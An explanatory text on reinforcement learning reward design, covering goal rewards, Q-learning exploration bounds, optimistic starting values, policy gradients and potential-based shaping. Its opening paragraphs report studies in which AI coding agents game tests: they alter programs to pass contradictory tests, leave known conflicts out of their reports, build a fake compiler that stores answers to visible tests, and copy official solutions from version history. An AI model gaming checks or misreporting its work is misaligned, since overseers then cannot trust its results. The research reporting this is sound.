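Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested newer models that had already finished training. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. For example, one specification required ignoring punctuation when checking for palindromes, but one of its tests required the opposite. They instructed the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. The design follows *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests of existing programming problems in the same way. In that study, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set and 2.9% in another.

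Ozer and Nti's main experiment ran each model for 120 episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, mostly by changing their programs to satisfy the faulty test. Only 27% of the cheating episodes ended with a report that clearly explained the conflict.

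Ozer and Nti then added a passage telling the models that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is an acceptable outcome. They ran 280 more episodes with these models and two others, and found no cheating. So their earlier results partly reflected an unclear instruction. "Accepted when all tests pass" is a goal test, and several models treated it as the task. The unclear instruction doesn't excuse the reports that left out the conflict, since the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had noticed it.

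A faulty test can also mislead whoever uses it to choose between programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build large programs using visible tests of single features, then scored the results on hidden tests that combined those features. In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a fake compiler that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure kept it because of its higher visible score. Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, a program passed the visible tests but failed the task because its parts worked separately and not together.

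How often agents cheat varies greatly from one model to the next. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 runs that had passed standard benchmarks. On one set of programming problems, they confirmed cheating on 73% of the problems that Claude Fable 5 had passed, often because the agent had found the official solution in the project's version history. The figure was 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1, and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions weren't identical, so the newer agents may have cheated less because they had less access to the solutions. When the auditors blocked the route an agent had used in three problems, they found that this was not always enough, because the same information could still be available elsewhere.

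### Conditions for a goal reward

A goal reward states the task correctly if all of these conditions hold:

- In every situation that the agent can bring about, the test passes only if the agent has done the task. It may miss some successes, as long as it misses every kind equally often.
- The agent can collect the reward only once, because the episode ends on arrival or because the state records the payment.
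- The designer considers all failures equally bad, including those that end the episode early.
- The designer has no preference between two successful runs, except perhaps for the faster one.
- The discount factor reflects how much chance of success the designer would give up for speed, and how the designer feels about uncertain arrival times. If every outcome is certain, any γ between 0 and 1 will do.

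Chess nearly meets the conditions. The rules define a win exactly, the game ends there, and it doesn't matter how many pieces the winner gave up. But a draw is better than a loss, so the third condition fails, and designers usually give a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. A search for a mathematical proof comes closer if a program checks the proofs, since a failed attempt does no harm and any valid proof will do. The mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement given to the program is the theorem they meant. A robot that crosses a furnished room meets the fourth condition only if the designer doesn't care what happens to the furniture.

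## Why is a goal-only reward hard to learn from?

A goal reward can specify a task perfectly and still give the agent nothing to learn from for a very long time. The agent must first reach the goal without any help from the reward, and then propagate credit for that success back to states far from the goal.

### Reaching the goal for the first time

Until an agent with a goal reward has reached the goal, every action has earned it the same, so suppose that it chooses at random. In the corridor, let h_k be the average number of steps it takes to get from square k to square k + 1. In square 0 half of its attempts fail, so h₀ = 2. In any later square, half of its attempts take it back to square k - 1, and it has to return to k before it can try again:

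h_k = 1 + ½(h_{k-1} + h_k), and therefore h_k = h_{k-1} + 2

The averages are 2, 4, 6 and so on, and they add up to n(n + 1) for the whole corridor. For n = 20 that is 420 steps. (If the agent can only go right from square 0, the averages are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the total is n², or 400.)

Now suppose that every wrong move returns the agent to square 0. Let E_k be the average time from square 0 to square k. To reach square k + 1, the agent first has to reach k and then take one more step, which half the time sends it back to the beginning:

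E_{k+1} = E_k + 1 + ½E_{k+1}, and therefore E_{k+1} = 2E_k + 2

This gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and in general 2^(n+1) - 2. For n = 20 the average is 2,097,150 steps. The number of squares, the shortest route and the reward are the same as before, and only the effect of a wrong move has changed.

A slight bias away from the goal also matters a great deal over long distances. The middle column below is for an agent that goes back one square after a wrong move, as in the ordinary corridor, but makes a wrong move 55% of the time:

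| Steps to the goal | Back one square, 50% wrong | Back one square, 55% wrong | Back to the start, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 45 | 62 |
| 10 | 110 | 254 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 420 | 2,788 | 2,097,150 |
| 40 | 1,640 | about 168,000 | about 2.2 trillion |

Whitehead (1991) proved a general version of this for worlds in which every state has the same mix of good and bad moves. If the moves away from the goal outnumber the moves towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the size of the world. Whitehead expects this to be the usual case. A robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random will mostly do something useless or harmful, because the parts have to go together in a particular order.

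In many tasks a wrong move ends the episode. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a chain of this kind, where a random episode succeeds only if every move is right. With 20 moves and two choices per move, one random episode in 1,048,576 succeeds. The average episode lasts just under two moves, so reaching the goal for the first time takes 2,097,150 moves on average.

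*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) compares two tasks in which an agent has to stack all the blocks from a table on a platform, adding or removing one block at a time. In the first task, a removed block goes back on the table, while in the second, removing a block knocks the whole stack over. Both tasks have the same numbers of states and actions and the same greatest distance to the goal. With 50 blocks, an agent that acts at random needs about 5,000 actions on average to finish the first task and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ to finish the second.

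Koenig also proved that a random agent's average time to reach the goal grows no faster than n³, where n is now the number of states, if every state has as many actions leading into it as out of it. This covers any world in which each action has its own reverse. Without this balance, a random agent can take far longer, even if it can undo any mistake in one step. In what Koenig calls a quicksand state space, two of the three actions in each state lead one step back and one leads one step forward. A random agent there needs about 4.2 million steps on average to get 20 steps ahead.

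### Q-learning with a goal reward

The second difficulty depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each state and action. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Set every Q(s, a) to the same starting value, usually 0.
2. Observe the current state s. If it is the goal, end the episode.
3. Take the action a with the highest Q(s, a), and choose among ties at random or by some fixed rule.
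4. Observe the reward r and the next state s'.
5. Replace Q(s, a) with (1 - α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s', a')], where the maximum counts as 0 if s' is the goal.
6. Return to step 2.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. If every action has a fixed outcome, there is nothing to average, so α can be 1 and the new estimate is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s', a').

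Suppose a corridor has four squares, numbered 0 to 3, with the goal in square 3. Under the goal reward with γ = 0.9, every update before the agent first reaches the goal computes 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The table doesn't change, so it holds no record of which actions the agent has tried. If the agent always broke ties by going left, it would stay in square 0 forever. If it breaks ties at random, it reaches the goal after 12 steps on average.

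That arrival changes one number, the value of going right from square 2. In the second episode the agent wanders again until it steps from square 1 to square 2, and this step gives "right" in square 1 a value of 0.9 × 1. In the third episode the news reaches square 0:

| Episode | Average steps | "Right" in square 0, afterwards | "Right" in square 1, afterwards | "Right" in square 2, afterwards |
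|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In each episode, the agent learns which direction to take from one more square. In a corridor where the goal is 20 steps from the start, it needs 20 episodes and about 3,270 steps on average to learn the whole route. Only 420 of those steps come before it first reaches the goal.

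The agent can avoid most of this extra experience by remembering its steps and repeating the updates from memory. If it replays the first successful episode backwards, it learns the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in one pass. An agent that knows the dynamics can also update its values without moving. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) proves that, if outcomes are certain, such an agent needs to update the whole table only as many times as there are steps from the start to the goal. Neither method helps the agent reach the goal for the first time. Koenig points out that replay leaves the values unchanged until then, because it only repeats updates from 0 to 0.

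### Q-learning with a step penalty

Now use the step penalty in the same four-square corridor, with γ = 1, and let every tie go to the left. This rule would trap the agent in square 0 under the goal reward. Here the first episode goes like this:

| Step | Square | Action | Next square | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | 0 | -1 |
| 2 | 0 | right | 1 | -1 |
| 3 | 1 | left | 0 | -2 |
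| 4 | 0 | left | 0 | -2 |
| 5 | 0 | right | 1 | -1 |
| 6 | 1 | right | 2 | -1 |
| 7 | 2 | left | 1 | -2 |
| 8 | 1 | right | 2 | -1 |
| 9 | 2 | right | 3 (goal) | -1 |

After the first step, "left" in square 0 has the value -1 and "right" still has 0, so the agent goes right. An action it has tried now looks worse than one it hasn't, so the agent works through the untried actions even though the penalty is the same in every direction. The later episodes take 3 steps, then 7, then 3 every time. In the seven-step episode, the agent tries left again because it has learned that going right from square 0 brings a total penalty of at least 2, the same as its current estimate for going left.

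The method depends on the penalties also spreading from state to state. Koenig analysed a simpler rule under which the agent always takes the action it has chosen least often in its current state. If mistakes send the agent back to the start, this rule can need exponentially many steps, as random choice can. Q-learning avoids this because each update includes the value of the next state. Once the agent has tried everything in one part of the world, the estimated value of moving there from neighbouring states starts to fall too. In the stacking task where the stack falls over, Q-learning with a step penalty needed 6,838 actions on average for 50 blocks, compared with 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for a random agent.

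### How long the search can take

Koenig and Simmons proved theorems about this comparison in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) and extended them in a 1996 paper. Their setting has a finite number of states, n, and every action has one fixed outcome. The agent always recognises its state and the goal, and it can get from any state to any other. It doesn't know what an action does until it tries it. They also assume that no two actions in a state lead to the same next state, mainly to simplify the counting.

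With the goal reward and zero starting values, Q-learning can do no better than wander at random, so its average time to the goal can grow exponentially with n. With the step penalty, the time grows at most in proportion to n³, however ties between actions are broken. Koenig and Simmons thus showed that changing the reward is enough to avoid exponential search. Earlier researchers had concluded that Q-learning needed an addition to the algorithm, such as a separate count of visits to each state.

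A short calculation explains the bound. Suppose that every action moves the agent to a different state, that γ = 1, and that U(s) stands for the highest Q-value in state s. The agent always takes an action whose value is U(s), and the update replaces that value with U(s') - 1. The sum of all the Q-values therefore changes by

U(s') - U(s) - 1

The U terms cancel along the agent's path because each step starts in the state where the previous one ended. By the time the agent reaches the goal, the sum has fallen by exactly 1 for each step. In the example above, the six latest Q-values add up to -9 after nine steps.

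But the sum can't fall indefinitely. The Q-values start at 0, which is too high, and each update adds one step to an estimate that is never more than the true distance to the goal. If no state is more than d steps from the goal, no Q-value can fall below -(d + 1). With e state-action pairs, the agent therefore reaches the goal within e(d + 1) steps. Since e is at most n² and d is less than n, that bound is at most n³.

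The calculation needs a small adjustment for actions that leave the agent where it is. With that adjustment and the exact distances, an agent in the 20-step corridor with resets always reaches the goal within 651 steps, while the random agent takes 2,097,150 on average. In the ordinary corridor, the same calculation gives a limit of 480 steps, but the random agent averages 420, so the guarantee adds little where random wandering already reaches the goal quickly.

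Any method that starts without knowledge of the world needs at least on the order of n³ steps to reach the goal in some worlds with n states. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons arrange the states in a line and give each one an action to the next state and an action to each earlier state. In each state, an unlucky agent tries all the backward actions before it finds the forward one. There are about n²/2 backward actions, and the agent has to walk forward again after each of them, so it takes at least (n³ - n)/6 steps in total, which is 1,540 for 21 states.

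However, an agent that builds a map as it explores can find the goal in far fewer steps in some worlds. In one example from the same paper, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps to find the goal among 101 states. An agent that explores in the same order, but uses its map to take the shortest known route to each untried action, never needs more than 3,974, though it does more computation between steps.

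### Optimistic starting values

The step penalty helps only because the table starts at 0. Under this reward, every return from outside the goal is negative, so an untried action has a higher value in the table than any action can earn. Researchers call such starting values optimistic. Under the goal reward, 0 is the worst possible return, so the same starting values are pessimistic.

A designer can therefore keep the goal reward and change the table's initial Q-values instead, as Koenig and Simmons proved. If all the Q-values outside the goal start at 1 and γ = 0.9, the value of the first useless action drops to 0.9, the next may drop to 0.81, and the agent again prefers actions it hasn't tried. In the nine-step episode above, the values 0, -1 and -2 become 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the agent makes the same moves until it reaches the goal. The n³ bound also applies.

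The opposite change makes the step penalty as uninformative as the goal reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every value starts at -10, which is the return of an agent that never reaches the goal. The first update then computes -1 + 0.9 × (-10) = -10, so the values don't change and the agent wanders. With discounting, the two rewards define the same task, and how hard the search is depends on how the starting values compare with the possible returns.

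Optimistic starting values can also slow learning, because the agent has to bring every inflated estimate down. In *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and DeJong (2005) tested an agent on a chain of states with random slips back to the start. The agent learned faster with starting values that were too low, but not zero, than with optimistic ones. With zero starting values, it did no better than random choice.

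They then added an easier goal with a reward of 1, while the difficult one was worth 10. The agents with pessimistic values soon found the easy goal and kept returning to it. They took so long to leave it that an agent that explored at random learned the right policy sooner. The optimistic agent's speed advantage over the pessimistic ones grew exponentially with the length of the chain, because the unexplored branch still looked attractive after the agent had found the small reward.

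### Where the guarantee stops

When outcomes are random, a few unlucky tries can push the estimate for the best action below its true value. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never try that action again, and so never correct the estimate. Lim and DeJong reduce this risk with a small constant learning rate. They prove that, with this learning rate and optimistic starting values, each update will with high probability leave the estimates no more than a chosen margin below their true values.

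Chance can also make the task itself slow. Suppose the right move in the 20-step corridor succeeds only 80% of the time, and a failure returns the agent to the start. Even an agent that knows the best policy then needs about 429 steps on average to reach the goal. If the goal is 100 steps away, it needs about 25 billion. No reward or starting value can lower these averages.

Later researchers proved polynomial bounds for random environments under additional conditions. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of such results, includes a 1998 theorem by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. A polynomial bound doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm. In Lim and DeJong's tests on chains of up to ten states, Kearns and Singh's method was many orders of magnitude slower than Q-learning with random exploration.

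The number of states is a more serious limit in practice. A robot arm with ten joints, each with ten possible positions, has 10¹⁰ states, and the cube of that is 10³⁰. If the positions are continuous, the agent may never be in exactly the same state twice, so a table with one entry per state is useless.

Agents in large worlds therefore replace the table with a function, often a neural network, that estimates values for states they have never visited. This makes optimistic starting values hard to maintain. A designer can make a new network output high values everywhere, but training it on a few familiar states also changes its output for unfamiliar ones. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) explains that the high values may disappear after a little training, before the agent has visited the states they were meant to encourage it to explore. The paper proposes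 letting the network start low and adding a separate bonus to the estimates for actions the agent has rarely tried.

Simpler functions, which add up weighted features of the state, have a related problem. Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the designer has to know the scale of the rewards to choose a high enough initial value. The features must also have the same overall size in every state, or some states will start with higher values than others.

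A neural network can also make the search easier than the theory for tabular methods predicts. If "right" is the correct action everywhere in a chain, a network that has learned this for the first few squares may apply it to the rest. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) reports that a network could suddenly solve the whole chain this way. The paper therefore assigns the correct action for each square at random, so that success depends on exploration rather than a lucky generalisation.

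### Methods that adjust the policy directly

Many agents, including most language models trained by reinforcement learning, don't choose actions from a table of values. They have a policy with adjustable parameters, and a *policy gradient* method changes those parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. To estimate this direction, the agent runs N episodes and computes

(1/N) Σᵢ Gᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

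Here Gᵢ is the return of episode i, the inner sum runs over its steps, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes the chosen action more likely. Under the goal reward, each successful episode makes its actions more likely. A failed episode has a return of 0, so it adds nothing to the estimate. If all N episodes fail, the estimate is 0 and the policy does not change.

In the chain where any wrong move among the 20 ends the episode, a random episode succeeds with probability one in 1,048,576, so a batch of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing a success. A language model that fails every attempt at a problem similarly learns little from a reward for the final answer.

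A larger batch is more likely to contain a success, but even the exact gradient is tiny. According to the formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), the benefit of making an action more likely is proportional to how often the agent visits the state, multiplied by the action's Q-value. The agent always visits the first square of the chain, but going right there has a Q-value of only 2⁻¹⁹, because the agent must still make 19 correct moves by chance. Going right in the last square before the goal has a Q-value of 1, but the agent reaches that square with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁹. The product is the same in every square, about two in a million.

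*MADE* (2021) tests a similar chain with exact gradients, so sampling errors don't affect the result. It cites a proof that the ordinary policy gradient can still need exponentially many updates there. With an added bonus for moving away from regions the policy already covers, training quickly reached the best policy. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves more generally that the gradient approaches zero as the probability of receiving any reward does.

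In practice, the estimated gradient is often not exactly zero. Many methods subtract a learned prediction from each return, and errors in that prediction add noise that makes the parameters drift. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) models this drift as a random walk. In three or more dimensions, such a walk may never come near a given target. If good policies fill a sphere of radius r centered at distance R from the starting point, the probability of ever reaching them is (r/R)^(d-2), where d is the number of parameters. If r is half of R and there are 12 parameters, this probability is about one in a thousand. Real networks have far more parameters, although good policies needn't form a single small sphere.

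The step penalty removes this difficulty for Q-learning with a table, but not for policy gradient methods. If the designer cuts off each episode after 100 steps, every failure has an undiscounted return of -100, so the returns give no reason to prefer one failed episode's actions to another's. A policy gradient method needs episodes with different returns, so under either sparse reward, some episodes have to reach the goal, or reach it sooner than others. With a hit rate of one in 20, a batch of 1,000 episodes would contain about 50 successes, enough for the goal reward to give the agent a clear direction from the first update.

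## What can be added to a goal reward without changing the best behaviour?

When an agent rarely reaches the goal, a designer can also reward progress towards it, but this can change the best policy. Suppose the designer of the corridor with squares 0 to 5 keeps the goal reward and adds a bonus of 1 for each step to the right, with nothing for a step to the left. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects 4.10 in bonuses and 0.66 for arriving, a return of about 4.75. An agent that paces between squares 0 and 1 gets a bonus on every second step, for a return of 1/(1 - 0.81) = 5.26. The best policy is to walk to square 4 and then step back and forth between squares 3 and 4 forever, for a return of 6.55.

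A smaller bonus can avoid this, but how small it must be depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the agent goes to the goal as long as the bonus is below about 0.27. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.02, and without discounting no bonus is small enough. Knox uses the undiscounted case as a teaching example in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. In that case, the return is the number of steps the agent takes towards the goal, so it gets a higher return by not finishing.

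Researchers have made this mistake in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot footballer that was rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring. It stayed by the ball and "vibrated", touching it repeatedly without trying to score.

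Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed both cases in a 1999 paper that also gave the standard remedy. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on that paper, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle case to a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so every round trip adds 1 to the total reward.

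### Potential shaping

The remedy is to take back on the return trip whatever the agent gained on the way out. The designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

Consider a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The added terms, discounted like any other reward, sum to

[γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N-1)[γΦ(s_N) - Φ(s_{N-1})] = γ^N Φ(s_N) - Φ(s₀)

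Every potential between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, and cancels. If the final state has potential 0, only -Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of a run that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. So every run from s₀ changes by the same amount, whatever the agent does and however chance falls. For every policy π,

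V^π_shaped(s) = V^π(s) - Φ(s)

Q^π_shaped(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) - Φ(s)

The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, because the identities hold for every policy. The designer doesn't need to know the dynamics.

In the corridor, let Φ be 0.2 times the number of the square, and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, some of the rewards are:

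| Move | Goal reward | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4 to 5 (goal) | 1 | -0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | -0.20 | -0.20 |

From square 0, the five added terms on the way to the goal have a discounted sum of exactly 0, because the penalty of 0.8 for entering the goal cancels the earlier added rewards. The two terms of a round trip between squares 0 and 1 also cancel, since 0.18 - 0.9 × 0.2 = 0. From square 2, the added terms have a discounted sum of -0.4 whether the agent walks to the goal or paces forever.

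Leaving γ out of the formula can change the best behaviour, and Parr remarks that practitioners sometimes do this. Suppose Φ(k) = k in squares 0 to 4, Φ is 0 at the goal, and the agent is in square 4. With the correct formula, entering the goal gives a return of -3 and pacing forever gives -4, so the agent goes in. If the added term is Φ(s') - Φ(s) while the return still uses γ = 0.9, entering still gives -3 but pacing gives -0.53, so the agent stays outside.

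### Bonuses of other forms

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a bonus does not have the form γΦ(s') - Φ(s), adding it changes the best behaviour in some environment with the same states and actions.

Without discounting, any bonus that is not a difference of potentials changes the best behaviour in some environment. If all routes between any two given states carry the same total bonus, the designer can fix a reference state and define Φ(s) as the total along any route from there to s, which makes the bonus a difference of potentials. A bonus that is not such a difference must therefore give different totals to two routes between the same two states. In an environment where the agent has to choose between those routes, and the one with the smaller bonus is slightly better under the original reward, the bonus can make the agent choose the worse route.

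The theorem applies when one bonus must be safe for all dynamics and all original rewards. In a single known environment, many other bonuses also leave the best policy unchanged. For example, adding 1 for each step to the right and -1 for each step to the left is not potential shaping when γ = 0.9, but the best policy in the corridor is still to go right. The same bonus does change the best policy if the goal is moved to square 0 and the agent starts in square 1. Stepping into the goal then earns 1 - 1 = 0, while pacing between squares 1 and 2 earns a discounted total of 0.53, so the agent never reaches the goal. A potential that rises to the right would also favour steps away from the goal, but it would not change the best policy.

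*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives another exception. In a task that never ends, a bonus does not change the best behaviour if its average over next states is the same for every state and action. The designer needs the transition probabilities to check this. Skalse and colleagues characterise every change to the reward that preserves the best policies of a given task.

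Potential shaping generally needs a transition reward, because the term it adds, γΦ(s') - Φ(s), depends on both the current state and the next one. A state reward R(s) can match this term only if the term is the same for every possible next state. If any state can follow any other, Φ must therefore be constant. A state reward of f(s) + g(s) can stand in for a transition reward of f(s) + γg(s'), but here f = -Φ and g = Φ, so the replacement is 0 everywhere and gives no guidance.

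With a state-action reward, the designer can add the average over next states, γ Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) Φ(s') - Φ(s), but must know the transition probabilities to compute it. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extends the method to potentials that also depend on the action, so the designer can recommend particular actions instead of only marking some states as promising.

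### The state where the episode stops

The proof works only if the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends. Otherwise the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains, and the agent can change it by finishing in a different state or at a different time.

Grześ illustrates the problem with two final states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. Suppose the designer gives the first state a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the total rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. With γ = 0.9, these are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the wrong state. The same happens for any γ above 10/99. Grześ had earlier proposed adding nothing on the last step, but that only moves the problem one state back, since the states just before the two endings can also have unequal potentials.

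Time limits create final states too. Suppose that Φ(k) = 2k in squares 0 to 4 of the corridor, that the goal has potential 0, and that every episode stops after 20 steps. Walking to the goal from square 0 still has a return of 0.66. An agent that is in square 4 when time runs out has a return of 0.9²⁰ × 8 = 0.97, so staying outside the goal is better than reaching it. The designer has to count the potential as 0 when time runs out, at least if the learning program treats the time limit as the end of the task. As Grześ notes, the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

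If there is no discounting and every run ends in a goal state, all goals can have the same nonzero potential, because the leftover term is then the same constant for every policy.

The rule about final states also explains when a designer can safely add a constant to every reward. Müller and Kudenko observe that adding c per step is the same as potential shaping with Φ = c/(γ - 1) in every state, except on the step that ends the episode. To subtract 1 per step with γ = 0.9, the potential is 10, and the final step has to subtract 10 instead of 1. The plain step penalty omits that correction, which is why it made jumping into the pit the better choice in the earlier corridor.

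### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping, which doesn't alter the best policy, has the same effect on Q-learning as changing the starting Q-values.

Take two agents that go through the same experiences with the same learning rate. One receives the shaping terms and starts with the table Q₀(s, a). The other receives only the original reward, but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). As long as their tables have changed by equal amounts so far, the next update is equal as well. The unshaped agent moves its estimate in proportion to

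r + γ[maxₐ′ Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] - [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

where Q is the other agent's table. Rearranged, this is r + γΦ(s') - Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s', a') - Q(s, a), which is precisely the shaped agent's error. For a step from square 2 to square 3 in the table above, with Q₀ = 0, the shaped agent computes an error of 0.14 from the added term. The other agent computes 0.9 × 0.6 - 0.4, which is also 0.14.

The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values within the state gives both agents the same choices or the same probabilities. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest Q-value, doing so with occasional random moves, and the common rule of choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value.

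Potential shaping therefore only gives the agent a head start, and a poorly chosen potential can do harm. Wiewiora warns that a potential that sets the starting values too low can bring back the exponentially long search that Koenig and Simmons found with the goal reward. Conversely, the constant potential of 10 makes an agent with a goal reward as optimistic as if its whole table had started at 10.

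If an agent stores its values in a table, setting their starting values is simpler than shaping the reward. Shaping is more useful when a neural network estimates the values, because a designer can't easily set the network's initial output for each state. The equivalence also assumes that Φ stays fixed. Müller and Kudenko note that a potential can change during training without changing the best policy, but that it then no longer corresponds to any set of starting values.

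Some methods gain little or nothing from shaping. If a policy gradient method weights all of an episode's actions by the whole return, shaping shifts the return of every episode from the same start by the same amount, -Φ(s₀). A batch of failures therefore still gives no information about which actions to prefer. Leaving a positive potential in place at the time limit would distinguish the near misses, but it would change the task. The agent can benefit from shaping if it also learns values and uses them to judge single steps.

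R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it, treats states it hasn't explored enough as terminal states with the highest possible value. Grześ shows that, as a result, only the potentials of these states affect where it explores. Any potentials of 0 or more for these states preserve the optimism on which the algorithm's guarantees depend.

### Choosing the potential

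The ideal potential is the best policy's value function. In the corridor with the goal reward, it rises from 0.656 in square 0 to 1 in square 4. Every step to the right, including the step into the goal, then has a total reward of 0, and every step to the left has a negative total reward, such as -0.19 from square 4. The agent can therefore choose the best step from the immediate reward alone. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train an agent, but a rough estimate of them can still help.

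Klassen gives the estimates that the 1999 paper used as potentials. On a grid with a step penalty, where moves succeed 80% of the time, the expected number of steps left is roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential was minus that number. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was then based on how many flags the agent had collected, which the state had to record.

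Even a potential that ranks the states perfectly may guide a learner badly. Müller and Kudenko used the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied the starting Q-values. The agent learned the task quickly when the values started at 0, though its behaviour took much longer to settle, but it still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or -1. Starting values that are too high have to come down first, as with any optimistic start. If they are too low, the first action the agent tries looks good even if it is wrong.

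They turn this into a condition on the first update. If all Q-values start at Q₀, a step with total reward r moves the action's value part or all of the way from Q₀ to r + γQ₀. The value rises only if r is greater than (1 - γ)Q₀. A useful potential should put the total reward above this threshold for steps towards higher potential and below it for other steps. Whether a step exceeds the threshold also depends on the starting values and the ordinary reward per step, so they compensate by adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state.

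In their grid experiments with a goal reward, the agent reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting values. With a step penalty of 1, the matching shift was again the only one that worked, but some runs still failed. Cancelling the penalty requires a large negative potential. The potential returns to 0 when an episode ends, so the final step brings a large gain wherever the agent is. Some agents kept returning to the spot where an earlier episode had run out of time. The shift also helped a neural network learn Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

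Smooth potentials can also penalise steps toward the goal. Suppose a corridor has 20 steps, the potential at square k is k/20, and γ = 0.9. The step from square 10 to square 11 raises the potential from 0.50 to 0.55, but the added term is 0.9 × 0.55 - 0.50 = -0.005. Every later step forward also gets a small penalty. Going back gets a larger one, so the best policy doesn't change, but an agent whose value estimates start at 0 will at first turn away from the correct action. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially. If each step forward multiplies the potential by more than 1/γ, the added term for that step is always positive.

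### Rewards for subgoals

Designers often reward milestones directly instead of using potentials. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* identifies a condition that makes this much safer, namely that the agent can reach each milestone only once per episode. Picking up a key meets this condition if the state records that the agent has it, but standing on a particular square doesn't, because the agent can leave and return.

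If every route to the goal passes the same one-time milestones in the same order, rewarding those milestones saves computation and keeps the shortest route optimal. An agent that knows the dynamics and updates its whole table in rounds then needs only as many rounds as there are steps in the longest stretch between consecutive milestones, instead of one round for every step to the goal. In the paper's example, a small grid with walls, the number of rounds falls from eight to three.

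If different routes pass different milestones, the agent may take a detour to collect more of them. Suppose the goal and each milestone give a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. A four-step route with a milestone on its second step has a return of 0.9 + 0.73 = 1.63. A six-step route with milestones on its second and fourth steps has a return of 0.9 + 0.73 + 0.59 = 2.22, so the agent takes the longer route to the goal.

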